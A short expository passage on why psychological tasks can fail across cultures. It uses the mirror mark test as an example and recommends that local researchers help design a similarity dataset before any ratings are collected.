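Some tasks fail when researchers use them in other cultures. *Navigating cross-cultural research* describes a test in which an experimenter secretly marks a child's forehead and watches whether the child removes the mark on seeing a mirror. Children in Western countries typically do so by 18 months, but in other cultures only 2 of 82 children aged one to six removed the mark. The other 80 may have recognized themselves but understood the situation differently.

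People who know the place are more likely to notice such problems in advance. McMillan and colleagues recommend working with local partners at every stage, and *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* warns against using them only to collect data. For a similarity dataset, local researchers would need a say in the wording of the question, the choice of objects and the rules for excluding participants. This has to happen before any ratings are collected, and it takes longer than posting a task online.
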